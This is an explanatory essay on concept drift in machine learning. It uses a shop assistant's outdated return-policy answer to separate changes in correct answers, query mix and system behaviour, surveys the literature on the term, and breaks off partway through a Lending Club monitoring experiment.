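# Concept Drift: When the Correct Answers Change and the System Does Not

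## Queries, correct answers and the three things that can change

Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between a system's inputs and their correct answers. The term comes from machine learning, where a program learns a rule from past examples and applies it to new cases. If the relation changes after the program has learned the rule, the program keeps giving the answers that used to be right. Spam filters, fraud detectors and news recommenders all have this problem, because spammers, fraudsters and readers change their habits. A chatbot that answers customers' questions has it too.

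Suppose an online shop has an assistant of that kind. Customers often ask how long they have to return a purchase, and the assistant answers "30 days", which is the shop's policy. On 1 June the shop shortens the period to 14 days, but nobody updates the assistant. It still answers "30 days", which is now wrong. The person who maintains the assistant may see only that its score has fallen. The correct answers, the assistant or the questions customers ask could have changed. Probability notation distinguishes these three possibilities.

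### The notation

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing among the cases where another thing holds. Suppose 1,000 customers write to the shop in a week, 100 of them ask whether their parcel will come tomorrow, and the parcel does come for 80 of those 100. The probability that a query is the parcel question is 100/1,000, or 0.1. The probability that "yes" is the correct answer, given that the query is the parcel question, is 80/100, or 0.8. The second figure is written P(yes | parcel question), where the bar means "given", and it doesn't depend on the other 900 customers. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.08, the share of all 1,000 queries that are the parcel question and have "yes" as the correct answer.

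Let X stand for the query, meaning everything the system has in hand when it must answer: the customer's message and any passage or order details attached to it. Let Y stand for the correct answer, the one that is right for that query at that time by some stated standard. For the return period the standard is the shop's written policy. A subscript t marks the date. P_t(X) is then the mix of queries on date t, and P_t(Y|X) is the distribution of correct answers for each query on that date. The multiplication in the parcel example holds in general:

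P_t(X, Y) = P_t(X) · P_t(Y|X)

The left-hand side is the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every pair of query and correct answer.

Before 1 June, P_t(Y|X) for the return period puts probability 1 on "30 days". For the parcel question, it splits 0.8 to 0.2, because the query does not contain enough information to tell which parcels will be late.

The system has its own distribution, Q_t(output|X), which is the probability that it gives a certain output to a query X on date t. If an assistant always gives the same answer to a question, Q is 1 for that answer, and if its answers vary, the probability is spread over several. "System" here means whatever turns the query into an output, including the model, its instructions and its tools. Engineers often use a broader definition. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), for example,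 also includes the data pipelines, the serving infrastructure and the people who run the system. Under either definition, an edit to the assistant's instructions is a change in Q, even if the underlying model stays the same.

### Accuracy has three factors

The system is right when its output matches the correct answer. (Outputs that differ only in wording, such as "14 days" and "two weeks", count as the same answer.) Its expected accuracy on date t is

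A_t = Σ_x Σ_y P_t(x) · P_t(y|x) · Q_t(y|x)

where the sums run over all queries x and all answers y. It helps to read the formula from the inside. For one query x and one answer y, the system scores if y is correct and y is also what it outputs, and the chance of both is P_t(y|x) times Q_t(y|x). Adding over y gives the accuracy on that query. Weighting each query by how often it comes up, and adding again, gives the accuracy overall.

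Multiplying P_t(y|x) by Q_t(y|x) assumes that the system has no information about the correct answer beyond x. If a tool fetches the parcel's tracking record before the assistant answers, the record must count as part of x, or the product will be wrong.

On the parcel question, an assistant that always answers "yes" is right with probability 0.8. An assistant that answers "yes" four times in five, to match the odds, is right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. It loses 12 percentage points because it varies its answer without any information about which parcels will be late.

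Suppose questions about the return period make up 10% of the traffic, and the assistant answers all of them correctly, along with 90% of the remaining queries.

| Queries | Share of traffic | Accuracy before 1 June | Accuracy from 1 June | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return period | 10% | 100% | 0% | 10 points | 0 points |
| Everything else | 90% | 90% | 90% | 81 points | 81 points |
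| All | 100% | 91% | 81% | 91 points | 81 points |

On 1 June the correct answer changes from "30 days" to "14 days", so P_t(Y|X) drops from 1 to 0 for "30 days" and rises from 0 to 1 for "14 days". Accuracy falls from 91% to 81%, even though the mix of customer queries, P_t(X), and the assistant's answers, Q_t, have not changed.

The same fall could have a different cause. Suppose the shop keeps its 30-day policy, but someone edits the assistant's instructions by mistake and the assistant starts to answer "14 days". The first row of the table again goes from 100% to 0%, and the total goes from 91% to 81%. Here Q_t has changed, while P_t(Y|X) has not.

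A change in the mix of queries affects accuracy differently in this example. If customers stopped asking about returns altogether, accuracy would fall from 91% to 90%. Changing the proportions of the two groups could not lower it further, because the assistant is at least 90% accurate on both. For a change in the mix alone to reduce accuracy to 81%, harder questions would have to replace easier ones within "everything else" until the assistant's accuracy on that group fell from 90% to about 79%.

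The correct answers can also change without a fall in accuracy. If the shop changes the policy and corrects the assistant on the same morning, P_t(Y|X) and Q_t move together and accuracy stays at 91%. This is still concept drift, because concept drift is a change in P_t(Y|X), whether or not it affects accuracy.

Other changes in P_t(Y|X) leave the system's owner with nothing to correct. Suppose the share of parcels that the courier delivers the next day falls from 80% to 70%. Accuracy on the parcel question also falls from 80% to 70%, but "yes" is still the best single answer.

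### How the term developed

The term "concept drift" goes back at least to 1986. In *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*, Schlimmer and Granger (1986) wanted a learning program that could cope with both errors in its examples and concepts that change. A "concept" in their sense is a rule that sorts cases into two classes, such as weather readings that predict rain and those that do not. They noted that after a volcanic eruption, combinations of readings that once predicted rain may no longer do so. They also saw that it is difficult in practice for the learner to tell whether a failed prediction is noise or the first sign that the concept is drifting.

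A second paper from the same year, Schlimmer and Granger's *Beyond Incremental Processing*, tested this with a program called STAGGER. They defined a single concept first as red and squarish objects, then as small or circular ones, then as blue or green ones. A large red square fits only the first definition. STAGGER's performance fell immediately after each switch, because the definition it had learned no longer fitted the new examples, but each time it went on to form the new definition. In the notation above, the experimenters changed P_t(Y|X) by hand, much as the shop does on 1 June. Unlike the shop's assistant, STAGGER received the correct classification of each example, so it could recover.

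In 1993, Widmer and Kubat introduced the distinction between "real" and "virtual" drift in *Effective Learning in Dynamic Environments by Explicit Context Tracking*. They used "real" for changes in the world, such as shifts in fashion or political vocabulary that change what people mean by "modern music" or "left-wing policy". Virtual drift occurs only in the computer's model of the world. It can arise because the model's description of each case leaves out a relevant feature, or because the training examples arrive in a skewed order. They added that the two can't always be clearly separated.

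Three years later, Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, tied drift to circumstances that the learner cannot observe. For example, "mild weather" means something different in Siberia than in Central Africa. Their practical case was a program that shifted work between computers in a cluster. It had data on the length of the queues but not on the kind of work in them. Whether a queue of a given length meant that a machine was overloaded depended on the kind of work, so the correct answer for the same queue length changed when the work did.

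By the time *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2014) appeared, the field had put these ideas into probability notation. Real drift became a change in p(y|X). Virtual drift had acquired several incompatible meanings, which the survey lists before defining it as a change in p(X), the distribution of inputs. This differs greatly from the 1993 meaning. When shoppers start to ask more about gift cards in December, the change is a real event outside the computer, but it counts as virtual drift under the later definition.

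Their survey illustrates the difference with a person who reads property news while looking for a flat. Articles about dwelling houses are relevant to this reader, but articles about holiday homes are not. If the news site gets a new editor, the writing style changes, but the same subjects stay relevant. If a crisis brings more articles about dwelling houses and fewer about holiday homes, the reader's interests still stay the same. Real drift happens only when the reader buys a house and starts to plan a holiday, because articles about holiday homes then become relevant and those about dwelling houses stop being relevant.

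### The disagreement over the name

Researchers disagree about what counts as concept drift. In the broad usage, any change in the joint distribution P_t(X, Y) qualifies, whichever factor it comes from. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) defines it this way, as a change in the distribution that generates the data, and treats real and virtual drift as two types. *Understanding Concept Drift* (Webb, Lee and colleagues, 2017) uses the term similarly broadly when it measures drift in single input variables and maps where it is large. In the narrow usage, only a change in P_t(Y|X) is concept drift, and a change in P_t(X) is often called "data drift". *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* (du Preez, Beling and Cody, 2024) describes the narrow sense as the same cases having one set of legitimate labels at one time and a different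 set at another.

The 2014 survey uses "concept drift" in both senses. Its abstract describes concept drift as primarily a change in the relation between input and target, but its formal definition includes any change in the joint distribution, and according to a footnote, drift that is not "real" is still concept drift.

The broad usage suits engineers who monitor factory sensors, because they want an alarm for any change, even when no prediction is being made. It also has a simple mathematical form. Hinder and colleagues attach a time stamp to every data point and show that drift is present exactly when the data and the time are statistically dependent, so a test for dependence can serve as a test for drift. The narrow version of the condition is that Y depends on time even after X is given, which is harder to check because it involves the correct answers as well as the inputs.

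The narrow usage is more useful to someone who runs a question-answering system, because the two kinds of change call for different repairs. Oliveira, Minku and Oliveira (2021) argue in *Tackling virtual and real concept drifts* that a strategy built for real drift may work poorly for a classifier under virtual drift, because the true boundaries between the classes have not moved. In the shop, a surge of questions about gift cards may call for better coverage of gift cards, but it leaves the correct answers unchanged. When a correct answer does change, as on 1 June, more examples from May would only reinforce the assistant's error. Using one term for both situations would hide this difference from the owner, so from here on "concept drift" means a change over time in P_t(Y|X), "query shift" means a change in P_t(X), and "system change" means a change in Q_t.

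Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, use the broad definition but describe real drift as a change in P(X|Y) rather than P(Y|X). The two are not equivalent. Suppose the correct answer to both "Do you ship to Norway?" and "Do you take credit cards?" is "yes". If more customers start to ask about Norway, that question makes up a larger share of the queries whose answer is "yes", so P(X|Y) changes even though the correct answers stay the same.

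Read and Žliobaitė also require drift to be unforeseeable. On a strict reading, a policy change that the shop announced in April would not count. That condition makes sense for an algorithm that has to react to surprises. It is less helpful for the owner of an assistant, because the assistant's answer is wrong on 1 June whether or not anyone expected the change. The definition used here therefore omits the condition.

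### Patterns over time

The literature classifies changes by how they unfold over time as well as by which distribution they affect. In sudden drift, new correct answers replace the old ones on a single date, as on 1 June. In gradual drift, the old and new answers both apply for a while, and the new one covers more and more cases, as it would if orders placed before June kept their 30 days. In incremental drift, the correct answer moves through intermediate values, as when a shop cuts the period to 28 days, then 25, then 21. In recurring drift, an earlier answer comes back, as when a shop grants 60 days every December and returns to 30 in January.

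The pattern affects how accuracy falls. In the gradual case, halfway through the transition, "30 days" is right for half of the customers who ask, and the assistant's overall accuracy is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.81 = 86%. Accuracy still falls by ten points in the end, but it does so over weeks, and the drop in any one week is easier to mistake for noise. Gama and colleagues distinguish drift from an outlier, a one-off deviation that calls for no adaptation. One customer getting 60 days as a favour is an outlier, because the shop's policy has not changed.

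Researchers do not agree on the names for different kinds of change. Some reserve "concept drift" for slow change and call the sudden kind "concept shift". They also disagree about recurring change. Hinder and colleagues count seasonal returns as drift, while Read and Žliobaitė treat hotter summers and cooler winters as part of the concept. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) set out to define the existing labels formally, but concludes that the definitions still needed subjective thresholds, for instance on how brief a change must be to count as abrupt. It recommends measuring the magnitude and duration of a change instead. Both are easy to state for the shop's return questions, because all of the probability moves from one answer to another overnight.

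## Why changed answers belong to the world and not to the system

On 1 June the shop changed its policy, but nobody changed the assistant. The notation separates these two facts because P_t(Y|X) contains the query, the correct answer and the date, but not the system. The system enters the accuracy formula only through Q_t. By this definition, concept drift is a change in the world that the questions are about. Two thought experiments help to decide whether a particular change is concept drift.

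### Freezing and replacing the system

In the freeze test, we suppose that nobody can alter the system's model, instructions or tools, and ask whether the correct answers can still change. The correct return period can, because the shop can rewrite its policy without changing the assistant's settings.

The replacement test is to imagine a different system answering the same queries and check whether the correct answers would change in the same way. If the shop had employed a clerk instead of an assistant, the correct answer would still have changed from "30 days" to "14 days" on 1 June.

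The tests give different results when someone mistakenly edits the assistant's instructions and it starts to answer "14 days" under a 30-day policy. Freezing the assistant would have prevented the error, and a clerk in its place would not have made it. The correct answer was "30 days" throughout, so this is a system change.

A frozen system can therefore become wrong. Concept drift affects every system that answers the same queries, although not always for the worse. An assistant that had always said "14 days" would go from wrong to right on 1 June. Updating the assistant neither causes the change nor undoes it. Correcting the assistant brings its accuracy back to 91%, but only the shop can change the return period from 14 days back to 30.

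Learning theorists also measure drift without reference to the system. Widmer and Kubat describe results by Helmbold and Long, who define the extent of drift as the probability that the old rule and the new one disagree on a randomly drawn example. If 10% of the shop's queries are about the return period and only the answers to those change on 1 June, the extent of drift that day is 0.1 for any assistant. With enough drift, no learner can perform well. In the extreme case, the correct answer to all queries switches at random between "yes" and "no" after each example, and no program can be right more than half the time on average. For two particular families of rules, Helmbold and Long also proved that no algorithm can keep its error below a chosen level once drift exceeds a certain limit.

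Concept drift is also distinct from the evidence for it. In the 2024 journal version of their survey, Hinder and colleagues define drift as a property of the process that generates the data, because two samples from one process can differ in whether they show drift. For example, the shop that grants 60 days every December changes its policy twice a year. Someone who checks monthly sees both changes, but someone who checks only at Christmas finds "60 days" every year.

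### Information missing from the query

Widmer and Kubat traced drift to "hidden context", meaning circumstances the data don't record. This is a problem for the claim that drift belongs to the world. In one of their examples, the fashionable haircut was different for Beatles fans and for the Depeche Mode generation. If the data included the generation, the answer might never change, which suggests that drift appears only when the query leaves something out.

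Let c stand for the missing circumstance. By the rules of probability,

P_t(y|x) = Σ_c P_t(c|x) · P_t(y|x, c)

Here P_t(c|x) is the probability of each circumstance given the query, and P_t(y|x, c) is the probability of the answer given the query and the circumstance. A change in either factor alone can change the left-hand side. For the return period, c is the policy in force. The answer under a 14-day policy is always "14 days", but the probability of that policy goes from 0 to 1 on 1 June.

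*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where c is a confounder, a variable that influences both an input and the outcome. In its example, doctors give a treatment more often to severely ill patients, who are also less likely to recover. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 90% of treated patients with a mild illness recover and 50% of those with a severe one, and doctors treat 20% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones. If half of all patients are severely ill, 58% of treated patients recover. If the severe share falls to 20%, 70% of treated patients recover. The treatment works as well as before at each level of severity, but P_t(Y|X) has changed for a system that knows only whether a patient was treated.

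Let X be a query, Y its correct answer, and T the date on which the query arrives. There is no concept drift if and only if Y is independent of T given X, which means that someone who already knows the query learns nothing more about the correct answer from the date. Hinder and colleagues reverse this in the prose of their 2023 survey, where they equate real drift with conditional independence. They correctly write "dependence" in the 2024 version.

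*Analysis of Drifting Features* (Hinder, Jakob and Hammer, 2020) formally defines drift by comparing the correct answers on two dates drawn at random from those on which the query occurs. If customers stopped asking about returns on 31 May, the new policy would not count as drift for that question, because the question and the new answer would never occur together.

Under this condition, drift disappears if X includes the date, because X then determines T and T cannot add any information. "How long do I have?" asked on 31 May and the same question asked on 1 June become two different queries, each with one correct answer. This does not help the shop, because its assistant still answers "30 days" to both.

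Attaching the policy text to each question is more useful. The question together with the 14-day text has the same correct answer in any month. On 1 June the attached text changes, so the concept drift becomes query shift, and an assistant that reads the text stays accurate. Passages attached to benchmark questions work in the same way. But concept drift returns if the text is out of date. For example, if the shop shortens the period and leaves the old page online, the query still contains "30 days" while the correct answer is "14 days".

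Adding a variable does not always remove drift. Barboza and colleagues describe a product for which demand depends only on price until a tax policy takes effect and the tax begins to affect demand. Even if a forecaster had recorded both price and tax from the start, the same price and tax would go with one level of demand before the policy and another after it, so the drift would remain.

In other cases the obstacle is practical. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) notes that the hidden variables behind drift may be impossible to measure directly. Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021), in *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, give the example of a recommendation system whose users' preferences depend on their mood.

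*Analysis of Drifting Features* points out that removing a feature from X, as well as adding one, can make drift disappear. Suppose half of the customers who ask "Can I return this?" mean a sale item and half mean a full-price item. On 1 June the shop reverses its rule, so that customers can return sale items but not full-price ones. If X includes the type of item, the correct answer changes for all of these queries. If X leaves it out, "yes" is right half the time both before and after, so there is no drift, but no assistant can be right more than half the time.

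Whether a change counts as concept drift therefore depends on how the query is described. This explains part of the disagreement between Hinder and colleagues and Read and Žliobaitė over whether seasonal change is drift. A relation that varies with the month drifts only if X omits the month. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) leaves this choice to the user, who names a context variable. The detector is meant to ignore changes explained by a shift in the context and react to the rest.

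Drift is still a property of the world, even though someone has to choose how to describe the query. Once the owner has decided what X contains, the shop's policy determines whether the correct answer for that X changed on 1 June, whatever any assistant replies. The choice does affect the replacement test, because an assistant that looks up the policy page has more information than one that does not. A fair comparison has to give both assistants the page, or describe the query for both by the customer's message alone.

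### Who decides what is correct

The return period belongs to the world even though the shop sets it and also runs the assistant, because "world" here means everything outside the system under evaluation. That includes the system's owner, whenever the owner makes rules that the system is supposed to report, as well as legislators and the people who write guidelines for judging answers.

Researchers count rule changes as concept drift. *How do I update my model?*, a paper about predicting how business processes will unfold, gives the examples of a bank that changes the age at which customers may apply for a loan and a hospital that starts requiring a COVID-19 test before staff see a patient.

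The standard of correctness must specify which version of a rule applies. If the standard is the policy in force when the customer asks, the correct answer changes on 1 June. The answer stays the same if the standard is the policy as it stood on 1 May, but few customers would want that answer after the policy changes.

The same applies when people judge the answers. Suppose a system sorts messages into complaints and other messages, and new guidelines tell the judges to count sarcastic praise as a complaint. If the current guidelines set the standard, the correct answer for a sarcastic message has changed, even though the message is the same. If a new judge carelessly ignores the guidelines, the labels change but the correct answers stay the same.

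Lesort and colleagues use a separate term, "criterion drift", for cases where the data stay the same and the learning criterion changes. Their example is a program that switches between exploring its surroundings and collecting rewards. They note that criterion drift and real concept drift both change the behaviour expected of the program, so an algorithm might handle them the same way, but criterion drift results from the algorithm's own choices. The new guidelines for complaints are not criterion drift, because people outside the system wrote them.

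The system's boundary also needs to be explicit. *What is model drift?* (Holdsworth, Belcic and Stryker, 2024), an IBM explainer, mentions data that arrive in a different currency after the pipeline supplying them changes. Suppose the shop offers free delivery on orders of $50 or more, and the assistant receives the order's value as a number with no currency. If an order is recorded as 48 and the unit is dollars, the customer has to pay for delivery. If the pipeline switches to euros and a euro is worth $1.10, an order recorded as 48 is worth $52.80, and delivery is free.

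If X is the number that reaches the assistant, the correct answer for 48 has changed, which is concept drift. If the system includes the pipeline, as in the broader definition of Naveed and colleagues, X is the order itself. Its correct answer has not changed, so the fault is a system change. Either description works, but an owner who switches between them will count the same fault in two ways.

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) calls changes caused by pipeline errors "unnatural drift" and changes caused by users or markets "natural drift". In its example, a model predicts which customers will leave a website, and the logs show a sudden drop in visits by younger users. Three different causes could produce the same statistical alert. If a marketing campaign has temporarily brought in more older shoppers, the engineers can wait. If a competitor's sale has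 changed how younger users behave, the model needs retraining. If the data format has changed without notice, the pipeline needs repair.

In one limiting case, the system itself determines the correct answer. Suppose the shop decides to honour whatever return period its assistant states. The assistant's answer is then correct because the assistant gave it, and the correct answer won't change unless the assistant does.

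### When the system influences the outcome

A system can also change the correct answers by influencing what people do. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In their example, a bank estimates that a customer is likely to default on a loan, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The influence can also make a prediction look wrong. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a forecast of a disease's spread that leads the authorities to take drastic measures against the disease.

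Nothing the shop's assistant says can change the written return policy, but its answers about parcels may affect deliveries. If it says "yes, it will come tomorrow" and customers stay at home as a result, the courier may deliver more parcels at the first attempt.

Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that deploying a model can influence both the inputs and the outcomes for a given input, so deployment can cause both query shift and concept drift.

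A biased coin serves as their simplest example. X is either 1 or −1, and the outcome Y is 1 or 0. The model's forecast of the probability that Y is 1 is ½ + θX, while the true probability is

P(Y = 1 | X) = ½ + μX + εθX

μ is the effect of X itself, and ε is the strength of the model's influence. If μ and ε are both 0.2 and θ starts at 0, the model forecasts 0.5 when X is 1, but the true probability is 0.7. Retraining on the resulting data gives θ = 0.2 and a forecast of 0.7. Using this model raises the true probability to 0.74, so the forecast is wrong again.

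| Times retrained | θ in use | Forecast for X = 1 | True probability for X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.748 |
| 3 | 0.248 | 0.748 | 0.7496 |
| Limit | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The limit is μ/(1 − ε), which Perdomo and colleagues call a performatively stable point, because retraining there returns the same model.

The tests now give the opposite results from those for the return period. If the model is frozen, the correct answers stay the same, because the framework assumes that a given model always produces the same distribution. If another model replaces it, the correct answers change in a way that depends on the replacement. Here every update before the limit causes concept drift.

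This objection succeeds against the claim that a system never causes concept drift. It does not show that the change is located in the system. The bank's model may cause more defaults, but what has changed is whether borrowers repay, and that is a fact about the borrowers. Perdomo and colleagues have a formula that separates the two roles:

DPR(θ, θ′) = E_{Z ~ D(θ)} ℓ(Z; θ′)

Z is an input paired with its outcome, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and E is the average. The model in use, θ, affects the outcomes. The model being evaluated, θ′, is scored on those outcomes and may be a different model.

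The replacement test can use the same separation by keeping the deployed model in place while a second model makes forecasts that nobody acts on. With θ = 0.2 in use, the true probability for X = 1 is 0.74 whatever the second model forecasts. The correct answers are the same for both models, so the test gives the same result as for the return period.

Identifying the cause of drift still matters because it affects what retraining can achieve. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a two-step cycle in which someone optimises the model, and deploying it then shifts the data distribution. An owner who overlooks the second step mistakes this shift for ordinary drift and keeps retraining.

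A model can also improve its score by changing the outcomes, which *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls "steering" as opposed to "learning". In the coin example, average squared error is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. When X is 1, that model forecasts 0.83 while the true probability is 0.77. Its squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.1875 at the stable point, where the forecast is exactly right. The error is lower because the model's influence makes the outcomes easier to predict.

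### Questions about the system itself

Some customers ask the assistant which version it is. Suppose the shop replaces version 3 with version 4. The update changes the correct answer, which would have stayed the same if the shop had kept version 3. For such questions, the system is part of the world that the question is about.

The definitions still apply, because being the subject of a question is different from answering it. If version 4's instructions still tell it to say "version 3" after the update on 1 June, the update has caused concept drift, since P_t(Y|X) has changed and Q_t has not, just as with the return period. If someone edits the instructions a week later, the system changes. Q_t now gives the correct output, but the correct answer is still "version 4", as it has been since the update.

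The correct answers to some questions about the system can change even when the system is not updated. For example, the correct answer to "Are you the latest version?" can change while the assistant is frozen, because the developer may release a newer version.

A few questions are about the assistant's own reply. If a customer asks "What is the first word of your reply?", the correct answer depends on the output. The accuracy formula assumes that the correct answer and the output are independent given the query, so it does not work for these questions, and an evaluator has to score them separately. They are probably too rare to matter for a shop.

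### The term "model drift"

Many practitioners call all of these problems "model drift". *What is Model Drift?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, defines it as a decline in a model's performance caused by changes in real-world data since its training. Holdsworth and colleagues define it as a decline caused by changes in the data or in the relation between inputs and outputs. They list three types: concept drift, data drift and upstream data change.

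In both definitions, "model drift" names an effect, which is falling performance. In Stanford HAI's example of a fraud detector from before the pandemic, the shoppers changed and the model may have stayed exactly the same, though the term suggests that the model moved. Holdsworth and colleagues also write that a model can "drift" from its original parameters, but a frozen model can't, because its parameters are stored numbers that change only if someone changes them.

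Under Stanford HAI's definition, the shop's new policy and a shift to harder questions both produce model drift if accuracy falls, even though the assistant stays the same. A mistaken edit to the instructions changes the assistant but does not produce model drift, because the data are the same as before. A policy change is also excluded if the shop corrects the assistant the same morning, since performance never falls. Some people instead use "drift" for measured changes in a language model's own answers, which are system changes.

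The same confusion affects the term "concept drift". *Measuring the Effectiveness of Adaptive Random Forest for Handling Concept Drift* first describes it as a change in the data's distribution, and soon after as what happens when a model's accuracy starts to decrease.

*On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) defines "model drift" more precisely. In the stronger of its two definitions based on optimal models, model drift occurs when no single model of a given type performs close to the best possible level in both of two periods. This depends on the data and the type of model together, not on how any particular model's score has changed.

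The parcel question shows how model drift in this sense differs from concept drift. When next-day deliveries fall from 80% to 70%, "yes" remains the best answer. If the assistant can only answer "yes" or "no", there is concept drift without model drift. If it gives a probability and is scored by squared error, the best forecast moves from 0.8 to 0.7. The best single forecast for both periods, 0.75, has an expected squared error 0.0025 higher in each period than that period's best forecast, so there is model drift as well. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues prove that when outcomes are yes-or-no, forecasts are scored by squared error and the type of model is flexible enough, this kind of model drift occurs exactly when there is real drift.

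With less flexible models, query shift alone can cause it. They show that this can happen with linear regression, which fits a straight line, but not with decision trees. Suppose the postage in dollars equals the square of a parcel's weight in kilograms. For parcels spread evenly between 0 and 1 kg, the best straight line rises by $1 per kilogram. For parcels between 1 and 2 kg, it rises by $3 per kilogram. If customers switch from light parcels to heavy ones, the shop has to fit a new line, even though the correct postage for each parcel has not changed.

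## Why queries and outputs alone cannot show that the answers changed

A short proof shows that an alarm based only on a question-answering system's queries and outputs cannot detect concept drift unless something else changes too. Owners would like such an alarm, and researchers have proposed many, because queries and outputs are easy to log. Correct answers are harder to obtain, because someone has to look them up or wait for an outcome.

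### Two worlds with the same log

Two hypothetical worlds are identical until 1 June, when the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14 in world B but not in world A. In both worlds, customers keep asking the same questions in the same proportions, and nobody changes the assistant.

1. The probability that an entry in the log consists of query x and output o is P(x) · Q(o|x). The correct answer does not appear in this product.
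2. P(x) and Q(o|x) are the same in both worlds, so every possible entry has the same probability in both. Multiplying over the entries gives every possible log the same probability in both.
3. An alarm is a rule that fires for some logs and stays silent for others. The chance that it fires is the total probability of the logs that trigger it.
4. That total is the same in both worlds, so the alarm fires equally often in both.

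An alarm that uses only queries and outputs fires equally often in world A, where the answers have not changed, and in world B, where they have. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it therefore detects the drift only 5% of the time. If the owner makes it sensitive enough to detect the drift half the time, its false-alarm rate also rises to 50%.

An average week in June looks like this:

| Queries | Number | Output | Correct answer in world A | Correct answer in world B |
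|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return period | 100 | "30 days" | "30 days" | "14 days" |
| Everything else | 900 | Various | Same as in May | Same as in May |

The log holds only the first three columns. Accuracy is 91% in world A and 81% in world B, but in both worlds the June log looks like the May log.

A longer log does not help, because P(X) and Q are the same in the two worlds, however exactly the owner knows them. The assistant's confidence does not help either, because the assistant computes it from the query. If it gave "30 days" a probability of 99% on 31 May, it gives the same probability for the same query on 1 June. Old labels do not help, because people collected them when the two worlds were identical. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the same reasoning to prove how many new labels a certain task requires. Both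 of its hypotheses imply the same distribution for the old data and the same distribution for the new unlabelled data, so only new labels can distinguish them.

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) extends the limit to worlds whose inputs differ slightly. Let δ be the total variation distance between the two worlds' input distributions, which is the most that the probability of any set of inputs differs between them. An alarm computed from the inputs has a detection rate at most δ above its false-alarm rate. If δ is 0.1 and the false-alarm rate is 5%, the alarm detects the change at most 15% of the time. If δ is 0, the alarm does no better than chance.

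The queries may change along with the answers. Suppose news of the 14-day policy makes customers ask about returns more often, and the share of such questions rises from 10% to 15%. An alarm can detect that rise. But in a world C, a clothing sale causes the same rise and the policy stays at 30 days. Worlds B and C produce the same log, so the alarm shows that the queries have changed but not whether the answers have.

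### Observations that count as ground truth

Let Z be any other observation the owner has, such as a complaint. If the probability of Z, given the query and the output, is the same whatever the correct answer is, the proof still applies with Z added to the log. If that probability depends on the correct answer, Z is partial ground truth.

Complaints are an example. In world B, a customer returns a purchase on day 20, as the assistant said they could, and the shop refuses it. Suppose 2% of customers who receive a wrong answer complain, and 0.1% of those who receive a right one. The 100 return questions in a week then lead to an average of 2 complaints in world B and 0.1 in world A. If some customers complain through the assistant, their complaints appear in the log as queries. P(X) then differs between the two worlds, so the proof does not apply.

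A chargeback, in which the customer's bank reverses a payment, works the same way. The new policy document is even better, because an owner who reads it learns the correct answer without statistics.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) acknowledges that a test for concept drift needs labels from after deployment, which are slow and expensive to collect. It suggests surrogate labels from rules of thumb, knowledge bases or auxiliary models. Surrogate labels help only if their source reflects the new answers. Labels from a knowledge base that the shop updated on 1 June would expose the assistant's error, but labels from an old copy would appear to confirm that "30 days" is right.

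Incomplete outcomes can also be informative. Sanderink studied a model that ranks shares by expected return over 20 trading days. One monitor waited the full 20 days before comparing the ranking with the actual returns, and another compared them after five. Sanderink scored both by AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen bad day as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is chance. The five-day monitor scored 0.796 and the 20-day monitor 0.714.

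The five-day monitor scored 0.760 on breakdowns with no preceding change in the inputs, while a monitor of the inputs scored 0.393. Sanderink notes that the second score is low partly because the input signal itself determined which breakdowns counted as having no warning. The study is also a simulation on past prices of at most 100 American shares.

Even labels show P(Y|X) only indirectly. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) points out that detectors typically infer drift from a classifier's errors and respond only when those errors increase. Such a detector would miss the policy change on 1 June if the assistant had always said "14 days", because the change would make that answer correct.

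### The Lending Club experiment

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested the limit on 1.37 million loans that the American lender Lending Club made between 2008 and 2018. Consumer lenders can wait one to three years to learn whether a borrower has defaulted, so they have a strong reason to want alarms that need no labels. Solozobov trained a simple model on the 2008 loans to predict default, left it unchanged, and computed four proxy signals for each later year.

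Two of the signals use the population stability index, or PSI. It is the sum of (p − q) · ln(p/q) over a set of bins, where p and q are the shares of new and old values in each bin. PSI is zero when the shares match, and a common rule of thumb is to treat anything above 0.2 as drift. Solozobov computed PSI for the borrowers' features, such as income, and for the model's scores. The third signal measures how uncertain the predictions are, and the fourth is the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of the model's confidence.

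Solozobov then altered the data in three ways. The covariate scenario adds random noise to three of the features. The mixed scenario adds exactly the same noise and also reverses up to 20% of the default labels. The pure concept drift scenario leaves the features alone and reverses up to 25% of the labels. These are the results for 2013:

| Scenario | PSI of scores | PSI of features | Uncertainty | Confidence gap |
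|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |
| Covariate | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
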